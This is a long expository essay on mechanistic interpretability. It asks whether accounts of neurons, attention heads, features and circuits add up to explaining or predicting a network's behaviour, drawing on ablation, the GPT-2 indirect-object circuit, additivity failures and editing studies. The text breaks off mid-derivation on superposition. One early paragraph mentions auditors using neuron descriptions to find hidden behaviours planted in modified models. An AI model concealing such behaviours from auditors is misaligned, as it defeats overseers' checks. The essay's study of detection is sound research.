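# Does understanding individual units add up to understanding a neural network's behaviour?

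## Neurons, features, circuits and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Most researchers in the field pick out a neuron, or some larger piece of the network, and describe what it responds to and what it contributes. They hope that enough of these descriptions would let someone explain the behaviour of the whole network, or better still predict it, but that could fail even if every description is right.

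Suppose someone has a correct label for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. Given a new prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, this person can say something about the model's answer, because they can list many of the neurons that will probably fire (become strongly active). Labels for when a neuron fires have become good. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only those descriptions, a second AI model could tell text on which a neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

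A list of active neurons is not enough to predict what the network will output. One neuron in layer 28 pushes the Llama model towards the word "John", both on the Gospel prompt and on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that the automatically written description of when this neuron fires does not mention John. A better label would include "adds John", but a person reading it would still not know how strongly the neuron will fire on a given prompt, what the rest of the network will add, or how later layers will respond.

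This matters for safety because behavioural tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but not that it never will on an untested prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, include verifying the absence of a capability and providing guarantees beyond the tested inputs among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. They also see a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety. Partial knowledge is already useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs, and these neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. But while finding one bad mechanism requires a correct account of only one part of the network, ruling out all of them requires an account of every part and of how the parts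 combine.

### How a transformer computes the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next.

Each token in the prompt starts as a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, the model in the running example below). This vector encodes the token's identity and its position in the prompt. It is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a vector at each token position that every layer updates by adding its output. A typical layer has two parts, an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer.

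The attention layer moves information between positions using several parallel *attention heads*. At each position, a head computes a "query" vector, compares it with the "key" vectors at that position and every earlier one, and gives high weights to good matches. The head then takes a weighted average of information from those positions and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Researchers say a head "attends to" a word when its weight on that word is high.

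The MLP layer works on each position separately and contains thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron uses a nonlinear function to compute a single number, its activation, from the residual stream. It then multiplies a vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. The vector is fixed after training, so only the activation changes from prompt to prompt.

If $h_0$ is the starting vector, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention and MLP parts of layer $k$ write, then after $L$ layers the stream at a given position is

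$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k).$$

A final normalisation step subtracts the average of the numbers in this vector and divides by a measure of their spread. A fixed matrix then turns the result into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and another function turns the logits into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable.

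The sum is exact, which is a large part of why transformers seem so inviting to analyse part by part. Each term still depends on the earlier ones, because a layer computes its output from what earlier layers have written. The terms also interact through the final normalisation, which divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the same contribution from a neuron counts for less when the rest of the stream is large. On one fixed input, researchers can treat this divisor as a constant and calculate each part's share of a logit, but the divisor changes if they change the input or remove a part.

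### The units researchers study

Here, a *unit* is any part into which researchers divide a network. *Components* are the units that the architecture itself defines: neurons, attention heads, and whole attention or MLP layers. Researchers choose how finely to divide a network, and the number of units depends on that choice. Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 units if the units are attention heads and MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are neurons.

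Many neurons can't be described by a single label. A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts and affects the network's behaviour on each of them. A well-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions, so each neuron takes part in several features. But in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most of a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses developed from one original job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

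Polysemantic neurons are the main reason researchers also study *features*. A feature is a direction, or particular mixture of values, in a network's activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input or of the computation. A feature for French text might combine a high value on one neuron, a low value on a second and a moderately high value on a third, although none of the three tracks French by itself. Researchers have to look for features, often with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

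A *circuit* is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Its units can be heads, neurons or features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject ("The parents are", "The parent is"). When they held all but about 200 neurons at their average values, the remaining neurons reproduced the model's preference for the right verb form almost perfectly.

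### Ablation

That last step, overwriting units to see what changes, is the field's basic experiment. It goes by the name of *ablation*, a surgical word for removal, though nothing really gets removed. A transformer has no blank value for a component's output, so the researcher has to write something in its place. Three replacements are common:

- Zero ablation writes zero.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over a set of reference inputs.
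- Resample ablation writes the component's output on a different input, drawn at random.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. On one prompt, an attention head adds 8 to the logit for "Mary". A later neuron adds another 4 whenever the head's output is 6 or more, and the rest of the network adds 1. With nothing ablated, the logit is 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. On four reference prompts, the head's output is 2, 4, 6 and 8, an average of 5.

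| Ablation | Written in place of 8 | Logit for "Mary" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Resample | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 3, 5, 11 or 13 (average 8) | 5 on average |

So the head's measured effect is 12, 7 or 5, depending on the method. Zero ablation removes the head's whole output, including the 5 it supplies on a typical prompt. Mean ablation leaves that 5 in place and removes only what is particular to this prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains this distinction for attention heads. Without the later neuron, mean and resample ablation would agree on average, at a drop of 3. They differ here because the neuron responds in an all-or-nothing way, and real networks contain many nonlinear responses.

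Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of overwriting a component. It deletes the information the component carried about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers then compute as if the input were a different one, or they receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. Any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing, because the best constant also removes all the information the component carried about the input. For the median component on the task described below, the minimum was 11 percent of the damage under zero ablation, 33 percent under mean ablation and 18 percent under resample ablation. If they are right, standard ablations on this task mostly measure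 the effect of the inserted value.

How much the choice of replacement matters depends on the experiment. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a method for identifying the components behind a prediction. Ablating those components broke the prediction in 74 to 81 percent of cases, whichever replacement was used. In the reverse test, which keeps only those components and ablates everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases under zero ablation, 5 percent under mean ablation and 3 percent under resample ablation. The reverse test overwrites most of the network, so the choice of replacement can affect the result far more. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with zero ablation and mean ablation. They also compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of component types, which should be routine because ablating any large set of components hurts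 a model somewhat.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

One example recurs throughout this literature. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each. The model is tiny by present standards and the study is old for the field. The study remains the standard historical case because few behaviours of a language model have been explained in such detail, and because so many people have since checked the explanation. Researchers still use its task, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies the prompts on which GPT-2 small fails.

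The task is *indirect object identification*, or IOI. An example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject, and his name appears twice. The usual measure is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the subject's name. Over 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

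A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and answering with the one left. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small does much the same with 26 attention heads. They found these heads by working backwards from the output. At each stage they replaced a head's output along one route through the network with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference changed.

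Three *name mover* heads are nearest the output. At the last word of the prompt ("to"), they attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to into the prediction. They copy names in general. When the researchers fed name tokens through the part of each head that determines what it writes, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

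The model favours "Mary" over "John", the other name in the sentence, because of four *S-inhibition* heads, where S stands for subject. They attend from the last word to the second "John", and their output changes the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to the first "John". This output carries one signal for where the repeated name first appeared and another for which name it is. Wang and colleagues could reverse each signal separately by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference was close to 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, counting an intact signal as 1 and a reversed one as −1. With both reversed, the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

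Heads earlier in the network supply the information that a name has occurred twice. Three *duplicate token* heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Four *induction* heads also supply this information, using the output of two *previous token* heads, which copy information about each token to the position after it.

Two heads, called *negative name movers*, attend to names as the name movers do but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the score of the right answer. The researchers guess that this is a form of hedging, which would limit the model's loss when it is wrong. The remaining eight of the 26 heads are backup heads, which take over the copying when the name movers are ablated.

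Wang and colleagues ablated components by replacing their activations with mean values, because replacing them with zero gave noisy results. They took the averages over sentences with three different names, since averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats. They never ablated the MLP layers in the circuit analysis, so all the neurons stayed intact. In early checks, the model still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first together.

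## What it would mean for the parts to add up

Wang and colleagues name 26 heads in their account of indirect object identification and give each of them a job. Whether those jobs "add up" to the behaviour depends on what the phrase means, and people who disagree about it often have different claims in mind:

- *Determination*: the weights and the input fix the output.
- *Additivity*: the effect of changing several units together equals the sum of the effects of changing each one alone.
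- *Composition*: descriptions of the units, plus rules for how they interact, are enough to work out what the whole does.
- *Prediction*: a person or an algorithm with the explanation can foresee the behaviour with less work than running the model.

Determination is trivially true. A neural network is a calculation, and anyone who repeats it with the same weights and the same input gets the same scores, apart from rounding. But Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that this provides little understanding. Researchers can define an image classifier in under 100 lines of code, train it and inspect every weight, but if asked how it tells a cat from a dog, they could still only point to the weights.

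If a unit's description can simply be its weights, then the descriptions trivially add up to the whole network, because the weights and the architecture together determine its behaviour. The claim that the parts add up becomes interesting when the descriptions are much shorter than the weights, or use terms a person can reason with, such as "copies whichever name it attends to".

### Where a transformer really does add

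Additivity holds exactly at one place in a transformer, the sum that makes up the final residual stream. The steps from there to a logit are almost entirely linear. Write $x_c$ for the vector that component $c$ adds at the last position, and count the starting vector as one more component. The logit for a token $t$ is then

$$\text{logit}_t = b_t + \sum_c \frac{u_t \cdot x_c}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the number the final normalisation divides by on this input. Each token has its own vector $u_t$, which is the same for every prompt and combines the token's row of the output matrix with the other fixed steps of the normalisation. The dot product $u_t \cdot x_c$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, and $b_t$ is a constant.

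Each term in the sum is the *direct effect* of one component, meaning the amount its output adds to the logit when every other component's output and $\sigma$ are held fixed. Researchers can split an attention layer's term into one term per head, and an MLP layer's term into one per neuron, plus a term from a constant vector in each case. To explain why a model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", they replace $u_t$ with the difference between the two tokens' vectors, which gives each component's share of the logit difference.

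The split is exact only while $\sigma$ stays fixed. Suppose two components contribute 12 and 4 before division and $\sigma$ is 2, so their direct effects are 6 and 2 and the logit is 8. If a researcher removes the larger component and recomputes $\sigma$, it might fall to 1 because the stream is smaller. The remaining component would then contribute 4, so the logit would drop by only 4, from 8 to 4, although the removed component had a direct effect of 6.

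A larger omission is that direct effects don't show why each component wrote what it wrote. The S-inhibition heads, for example, are part of the reason that the name movers attend to "Mary", but their direct effects include none of that influence. The same gap appears in the invented example used above to compare kinds of ablation. The direct effects of the head, the later neuron and the rest of the network (8, 4 and 1) sum to the whole logit. Yet zero ablation of the head lowered the logit by 12, its total effect, because the neuron's output also dropped to zero. Zero ablation of the neuron alone would lower the logit by 4, and ablating both would lower it by 12. The separate drops sum to 16, which is more than the whole logit.

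### Two units are enough to break additivity

Additivity can fail in a system of only two units. Suppose units $a$ and $b$ both have the value 1, and ablating a unit sets it to 0. The output is either their sum or one of three logical functions: OR, which is 1 if at least one unit is 1; AND, which is 1 only if both are; and XOR, which is 1 if exactly one is.

| Output | Value before ablation | Drop when $a$ is 0 | Drop when $b$ is 0 | Sum of the two drops | Drop when both are 0 |
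|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $a$ OR $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ AND $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $a$ XOR $b$ | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The separate drops sum to the joint drop only for $a + b$. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither unit matters to OR, and that each is responsible for the whole of AND. For XOR, removing either unit alone raises the output, so each seems to suppress it, but removing both changes nothing.

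The test result also depends on the input. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is already 0, all four functions pass, because ablating $b$ changes nothing and the joint drop equals the drop from ablating $a$ alone. So a network can look additive on some inputs and not on others, and the test is informative only on inputs where both units are active.

A very small network showed something close to the XOR pattern. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 barely changed the score, but cutting only the connection from that neuron back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Silencing the neuron also removes this loop, along with ten other connections, so losing the loop alone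 was far worse than losing all eleven.

Fakhar and Hilgetag addressed this by lesioning units in many combinations and computing *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among those who produced it. They removed the units one at a time in a random order, recorded how much the score changed with each removal, and averaged each unit's changes over many orders. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most influential in the network.

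Shapley values always sum to the joint effect, but this does not make the units' effects themselves additive. In the two-unit example, both units get a value of 1/2 under OR and under AND, so the values cannot distinguish a pair in which either unit is enough from a pair in which both are necessary. Under XOR, both get 0. Predicting what happens when a unit fails requires knowing which function the pair computes, and Shapley values lose that information by averaging each unit's effect over the cases where the other unit is on and off.

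The three logical functions are still easy to understand. Anyone who knows the rule for XOR and the values of $a$ and $b$ knows the output. Composition and prediction both hold perfectly here even though additivity fails, so showing that a network's parts do not sum does not by itself prove that nobody can understand the network through its parts.

### Composition needs the organisation as well as the parts

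Philosophers of science have worked through much of this for other systems. Wimsatt's *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006) builds on the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between three kinds of system. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are simple statistics of the parts, such as an average. In a composed system, such as an engineered circuit, the arrangement of the parts also matters, but studying each part alone is enough to specify it fully. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what they are.

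Wimsatt's example of a composed system is an electronic oscillator. When an inductance, a capacitor and a resistor are connected in the right way to a voltage source, the circuit oscillates, which none of its parts does in isolation. A standard theory explains the oscillation and gives its frequency from the properties of the parts. Wimsatt still calls the oscillation emergent, because by emergence he means only that a property depends on how the parts are organised.

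He sets four conditions for the opposite case, in which a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. A property of the whole must stay the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for similar ones. Adding or removing parts must change only its amount. It must survive taking the system apart and putting it back together. And the parts must not help or hinder one another in producing it. The mass of a heap of sand approximately meets these conditions. So does the final sum in a transformer, provided that a researcher first freezes $\sigma$ and every component's output. The transformer itself fails the first condition, because swapping layers 3 and 9 would give both layers inputs unlike any they had in training.

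Wimsatt (1997) points out in *Aggregativity* that a system can meet these conditions to different degrees, and that how well it meets them can depend on how one divides it. This gives interpretability researchers a reason to prefer some units to others, since a division into features might come closer to additivity than a division into neurons, or the reverse. But he warns against getting additivity by approximation. Many curves look straight over a short enough stretch, and people then forget that they are curves. In his words, "The models are aggregative all right, but the phenomena aren't". Direct effects carry this risk because they are additive only after a researcher has held fixed everything that could make them non-additive.

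Finding out how parts are organised takes its own experiments. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate three findings that are easily confused: that a component matters to a behaviour, what operation it performs, and how the operations depend on one another. In one of their examples, while a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a brain area called the anterior lateral motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might sustain this activity alone, both might do so redundantly, or each might need the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Together, the results suggest that either half can keep the activity going and restore it in the other, which a list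 of which neurons predict which movement would not have shown.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, defend a similar view against what they call the "divide-and-conquer" strategy in explainable AI. Researchers who follow this strategy choose a separate explanation method for each situation, such as one that marks which areas of an image counted most towards one classification. Despite the name, Kästner and Crook don't object to dividing a network into parts. They argue that however many such results researchers collect, they will not learn how the network's parts work together, which is its functional organisation, and so will not know what it might do in a new situation.

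One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Identifying the label as the influential part of the image is correct, but it doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict.

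Kästner and Crook want researchers to take networks apart and then put them back together. They describe how Chris Olah and colleagues did this with curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters over five early layers. Olah and colleagues traced how simple edge filters combine into lines and early curves, and how these combine into full curve detectors. One of them then followed that description to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the new network responded to test images much as the original did. This is a very direct test of composition, because the descriptions of the parts and the rules for combining them were enough to build a working circuit. However, it only tests curve detection and doesn't show how later layers use the curves.

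### Predicting the whole more cheaply than by running it

The parts of a system can explain everything it does in principle, but we may still have to study the whole to find out what it does. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a complex system as one whose many parts interact in such a way that the properties of the whole are not trivial to infer, even for someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction.

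Simon also describes a kind of system in which this is not so bad, which he calls *nearly decomposable*. Its parts fall into groups, and they interact strongly within each group and weakly between groups. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the temperatures within each room have evened out, though the rooms still differ, and after a few days the whole building has nearly one temperature. In a table of heat-flow rates between pairs of cubicles, all the large numbers are in square blocks, one for each room, and the rest are small or zero.

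Simon concludes that each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through some aggregate, here their average temperature. Once the temperature has evened out across the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Knowledge of the parts can therefore make prediction easier, because a few summary numbers replace most of the detail.

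Something like this happened with the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, whose effect Wang and colleagues could summarise with two signals. It is still unknown whether the rest of a transformer is like that. The architecture doesn't isolate parts from each other, since any layer can use anything that an earlier layer wrote into the residual stream.

Simon's reason for expecting systems to be nearly decomposable also doesn't carry over easily to neural networks. He admits that such systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems, and uses a story about two watchmakers to explain why they are common in nature. Each watchmaker builds watches of 1,000 parts and has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Whatever he is assembling falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. One watchmaker builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only a little work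 each time. The other builds each watch in one go and takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon argues that evolution likewise favours systems built from stable pieces. But ordinary training adjusts all of a network's weights at once from the start, rather than joining finished pieces, so researchers can't assume that a trained network is nearly decomposable and have to measure whether it is.

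Lillicrap and Kording are pessimistic about predicting a network's behaviour with little effort, for a different reason. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. They note that nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, although people have been writing instruction books for a very long time. They think networks that recognise objects or use language are more like Go, because most of what these networks have learned is particular facts about a complicated world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but nobody could derive these facts from a principle. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress an image classifier trained on the standard ImageNet data below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions were not readable.

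This is a good argument against one short explanation of a whole general-purpose model. It is weaker against explanations of narrow behaviours, some of which may be closer to tic-tac-toe. It also allows for an explanation that is very long but easy to consult, like an encyclopedia, if a given question needs only a few of its entries. The entries would then have to meet Simon's condition of not interacting much.

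Evidence for an explanation also has to go beyond the data used to produce it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish an explanation's accuracy on existing observations from its "fruitfulness", the probability it assigns to later observations. They mention two research teams whose explanations of how a model performs the same algorithmic task both looked valid but described inconsistent mechanisms. When two explanations fit the existing data equally well, a new case where their predictions differ can help decide between them.

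People can sometimes predict a network's behaviour without understanding its parts. Someone who has seen GPT-2 small's results on indirect object identification, but has never looked inside the model, can predict that it will prefer the correct name on the next such prompt and will almost always be right. An account of the model's heads adds predictive power when it improves on predictions based on past results, for instance by identifying the prompts on which the model will fail.

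### A microprocessor as a test case

It would help to try the methods on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried them on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. Engineers understand this chip at every level. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions that the chip fetches from memory one after another. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect, which gave Jonas and Kording a simulation accurate enough to run games. They treated the chip as if it were a brain and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

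Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and the remaining 385 each stopped one or two. Additivity fails here as it does for AND. Disabling any one of those 1,560 transistors is enough to stop Donkey Kong, so adding up their separate effects gives 1,560 lost games when only one could be lost. Jonas and Kording also say it would be grossly misleading to call a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that one game happened to need while starting up.

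Other methods did little better. Five transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of them had a direct role in setting that brightness. Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet treating them as independent gave very poor predictions of how many would switch on together. A search for a few patterns underlying the activity of the whole chip did recover its clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but this is still far from explaining how the chip computes.

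The simulation reproduced the whole chip's behaviour from its transistors and wiring, but it was too slow to play a game for any reasonable time, so it was not a practical way to predict what the chip would do. An engineer who knows that one block of transistors is an adder can predict its output for 2 + 3 without simulating any of them. Engineers understand the chip through its parts, so it is not evidence against understanding a system that way. Single lesions and activity recordings failed to produce the engineers' kind of understanding.

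When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some in the audience told him he was attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski gave more specific objections in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He said that brains have many redundant circuits that can take over when others fail, and that their responses to the same situation vary. A chip can run any program, he argued, while in the brain "the software is the hardware". He also noted that brains were shaped by evolution, whereas a small team designed the chip.

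Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips differ, but see little reason to think that the methods would work better on the brain, which is more complicated. They concede that their lesions might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a game. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the problem to lesioning one element at a time. Their combined lesions would probably rank the transistors more fairly by their importance to Donkey Kong, but the ranking would still not show that some of the transistors together form an adder.

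Sejnowski's objections only partly carry over to neural networks, which resemble the chip in some ways and the brain in others. A transformer computes the same scores each time from the same input, and researchers can record and change anything inside it, as they can with the chip. But like a brain, it has backup parts and mechanisms that nobody designed, so it is closer to Levins's evolved systems than to his composed ones. Its software is also part of its hardware. The chip loads Donkey Kong from a cartridge, so no transistor could have been specialised for the game, whereas training could in principle produce a head that only identifies indirect objects. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at ablation on that one task, they could easily have mistaken the name movers in GPT-2 small for such heads.

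## Single neurons and distributed representations

A head's role on one task is a poor guide to its role in general, and the same is true of neurons and features. For any of these units, researchers can measure what it responds to, what the network loses without it, and what they can change by editing it, but one of these results doesn't imply another. If a neuron fires for beds, the network may still recognise beds without it, and editing it may not be the best way to change how the network treats beds. A good part of the dispute over whether single neurons are worth studying comes from inferring one of these results from another.

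### Selective units and important units

The dispute began with image classifiers, in which researchers kept finding units that respond to one recognisable thing. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They gave each unit a score for class selectivity,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

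where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity on all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8.

They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods built around highly selective units may mislead, although they had tested selectivity only for whole classes,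 not simpler features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging over all classes hid the effect. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place, then ablated individual units. One unit in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

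For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest drop tended to be bigger for more selective units. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some class will do badly by chance. But chance would not explain why removing the unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy most on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

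Both results hold, because a selective unit can matter a great deal to a few classes while hardly affecting average accuracy across all classes. But even those classes depend on more than one unit. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, its accuracy fell by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40.

Neither team could show whether a network needs selective units, because both ablated units in networks that already had them. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that this reliance on ablating single units could account for the conflicting results in the literature. Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by adding a term to the training objective that discourages class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need class selectivity, and that learning it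 made them worse in some cases. A trained network can therefore rely on a bed detector that it did not need to learn. Brains may be similar. Hu and colleagues describe recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read the task variables after leaving out the individually selective neurons.

Language models also contain units whose labels are accurate but which have little effect on the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines features in layer 9 of GPT-2 on the indirect object task. The ten features that stood out most each fire when one particular name is the indirect object. With nothing ablated, the logit difference averaged 3.71. Ablating one of these features lowered it by 0.67 on prompts with that feature's name and barely changed it on other prompts. With fifteen such features ablated at once, the model still ranked the right name higher on 98 percent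 of prompts. Each feature matters mainly for its own name, which makes the 98 percent less striking, but the 0.67 loss is small even on prompts with that name.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports an even smaller effect in a language model with an unusual, logic-based design. One unit distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words, but ablating it hardly changed any prediction, because many other units carry the same distinction. The unit's activity is still good evidence that the model is using the distinction.

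### Locating a fact and editing it

Editing looks like a stronger test than ablation. If changing one layer makes a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, this suggests that the model stored the tower's location there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

They located facts by *causal tracing*. For the prompt "Paris is located in", the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Paris" so that the model no longer answers "France". The researcher then restores the original internal values at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how far the probability of "France" recovers. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact. They edited facts mainly with ROME, which alters the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME's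 developers had used causal tracing to decide which layer to edit.

Contrary to what that reasoning predicts, edits to 652 facts did not work best in the layers where tracing located the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 percent.

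ROME alone may be a weak test of tracing, because its average success was above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation to explain. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in success on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Its relationship with editing success was strongest when the editing task imitated causal tracing, including its noise, but was weak even then.

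Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have written into the residual stream. Tracing shows where a fact passes through on a normal run, but there may be many places where an edit could change the answer.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that editing many different sets of attention heads can make a model more truthful. Earlier researchers had picked out the 16 of 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads had much less effect, which seemed to be solid evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads. But when Wang and Veitch replaced the fixed vector with the best edit that training could find, random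 sets of 16 heads often worked just as well as the chosen 16, and both did about as well as retraining attention layers throughout the model. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time. For 5 of them, editing that head alone was enough, though none of the 5 was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

This doesn't show that every head is equally involved when the model answers a question normally, and the chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. But an account of how parts produce behaviour must include what each part does before any edit, and a successful edit is weak evidence of that.

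### Three features in two dimensions

Single neurons would be awkward units if networks spread each feature over many neurons and gave each neuron a share in many features. According to the superposition hypothesis, they do. An activation vector $x$ with $n$ dimensions is then a sum of feature directions,

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j,$$

where there are more features than dimensions ($m > n$) and most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero on any given input.

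The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. The best a network can do is to space them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

The dot product of any two of these is −0.5. To read how strongly feature 1 is present, a later layer can take the dot product of $x$ with $f_1$, which gives

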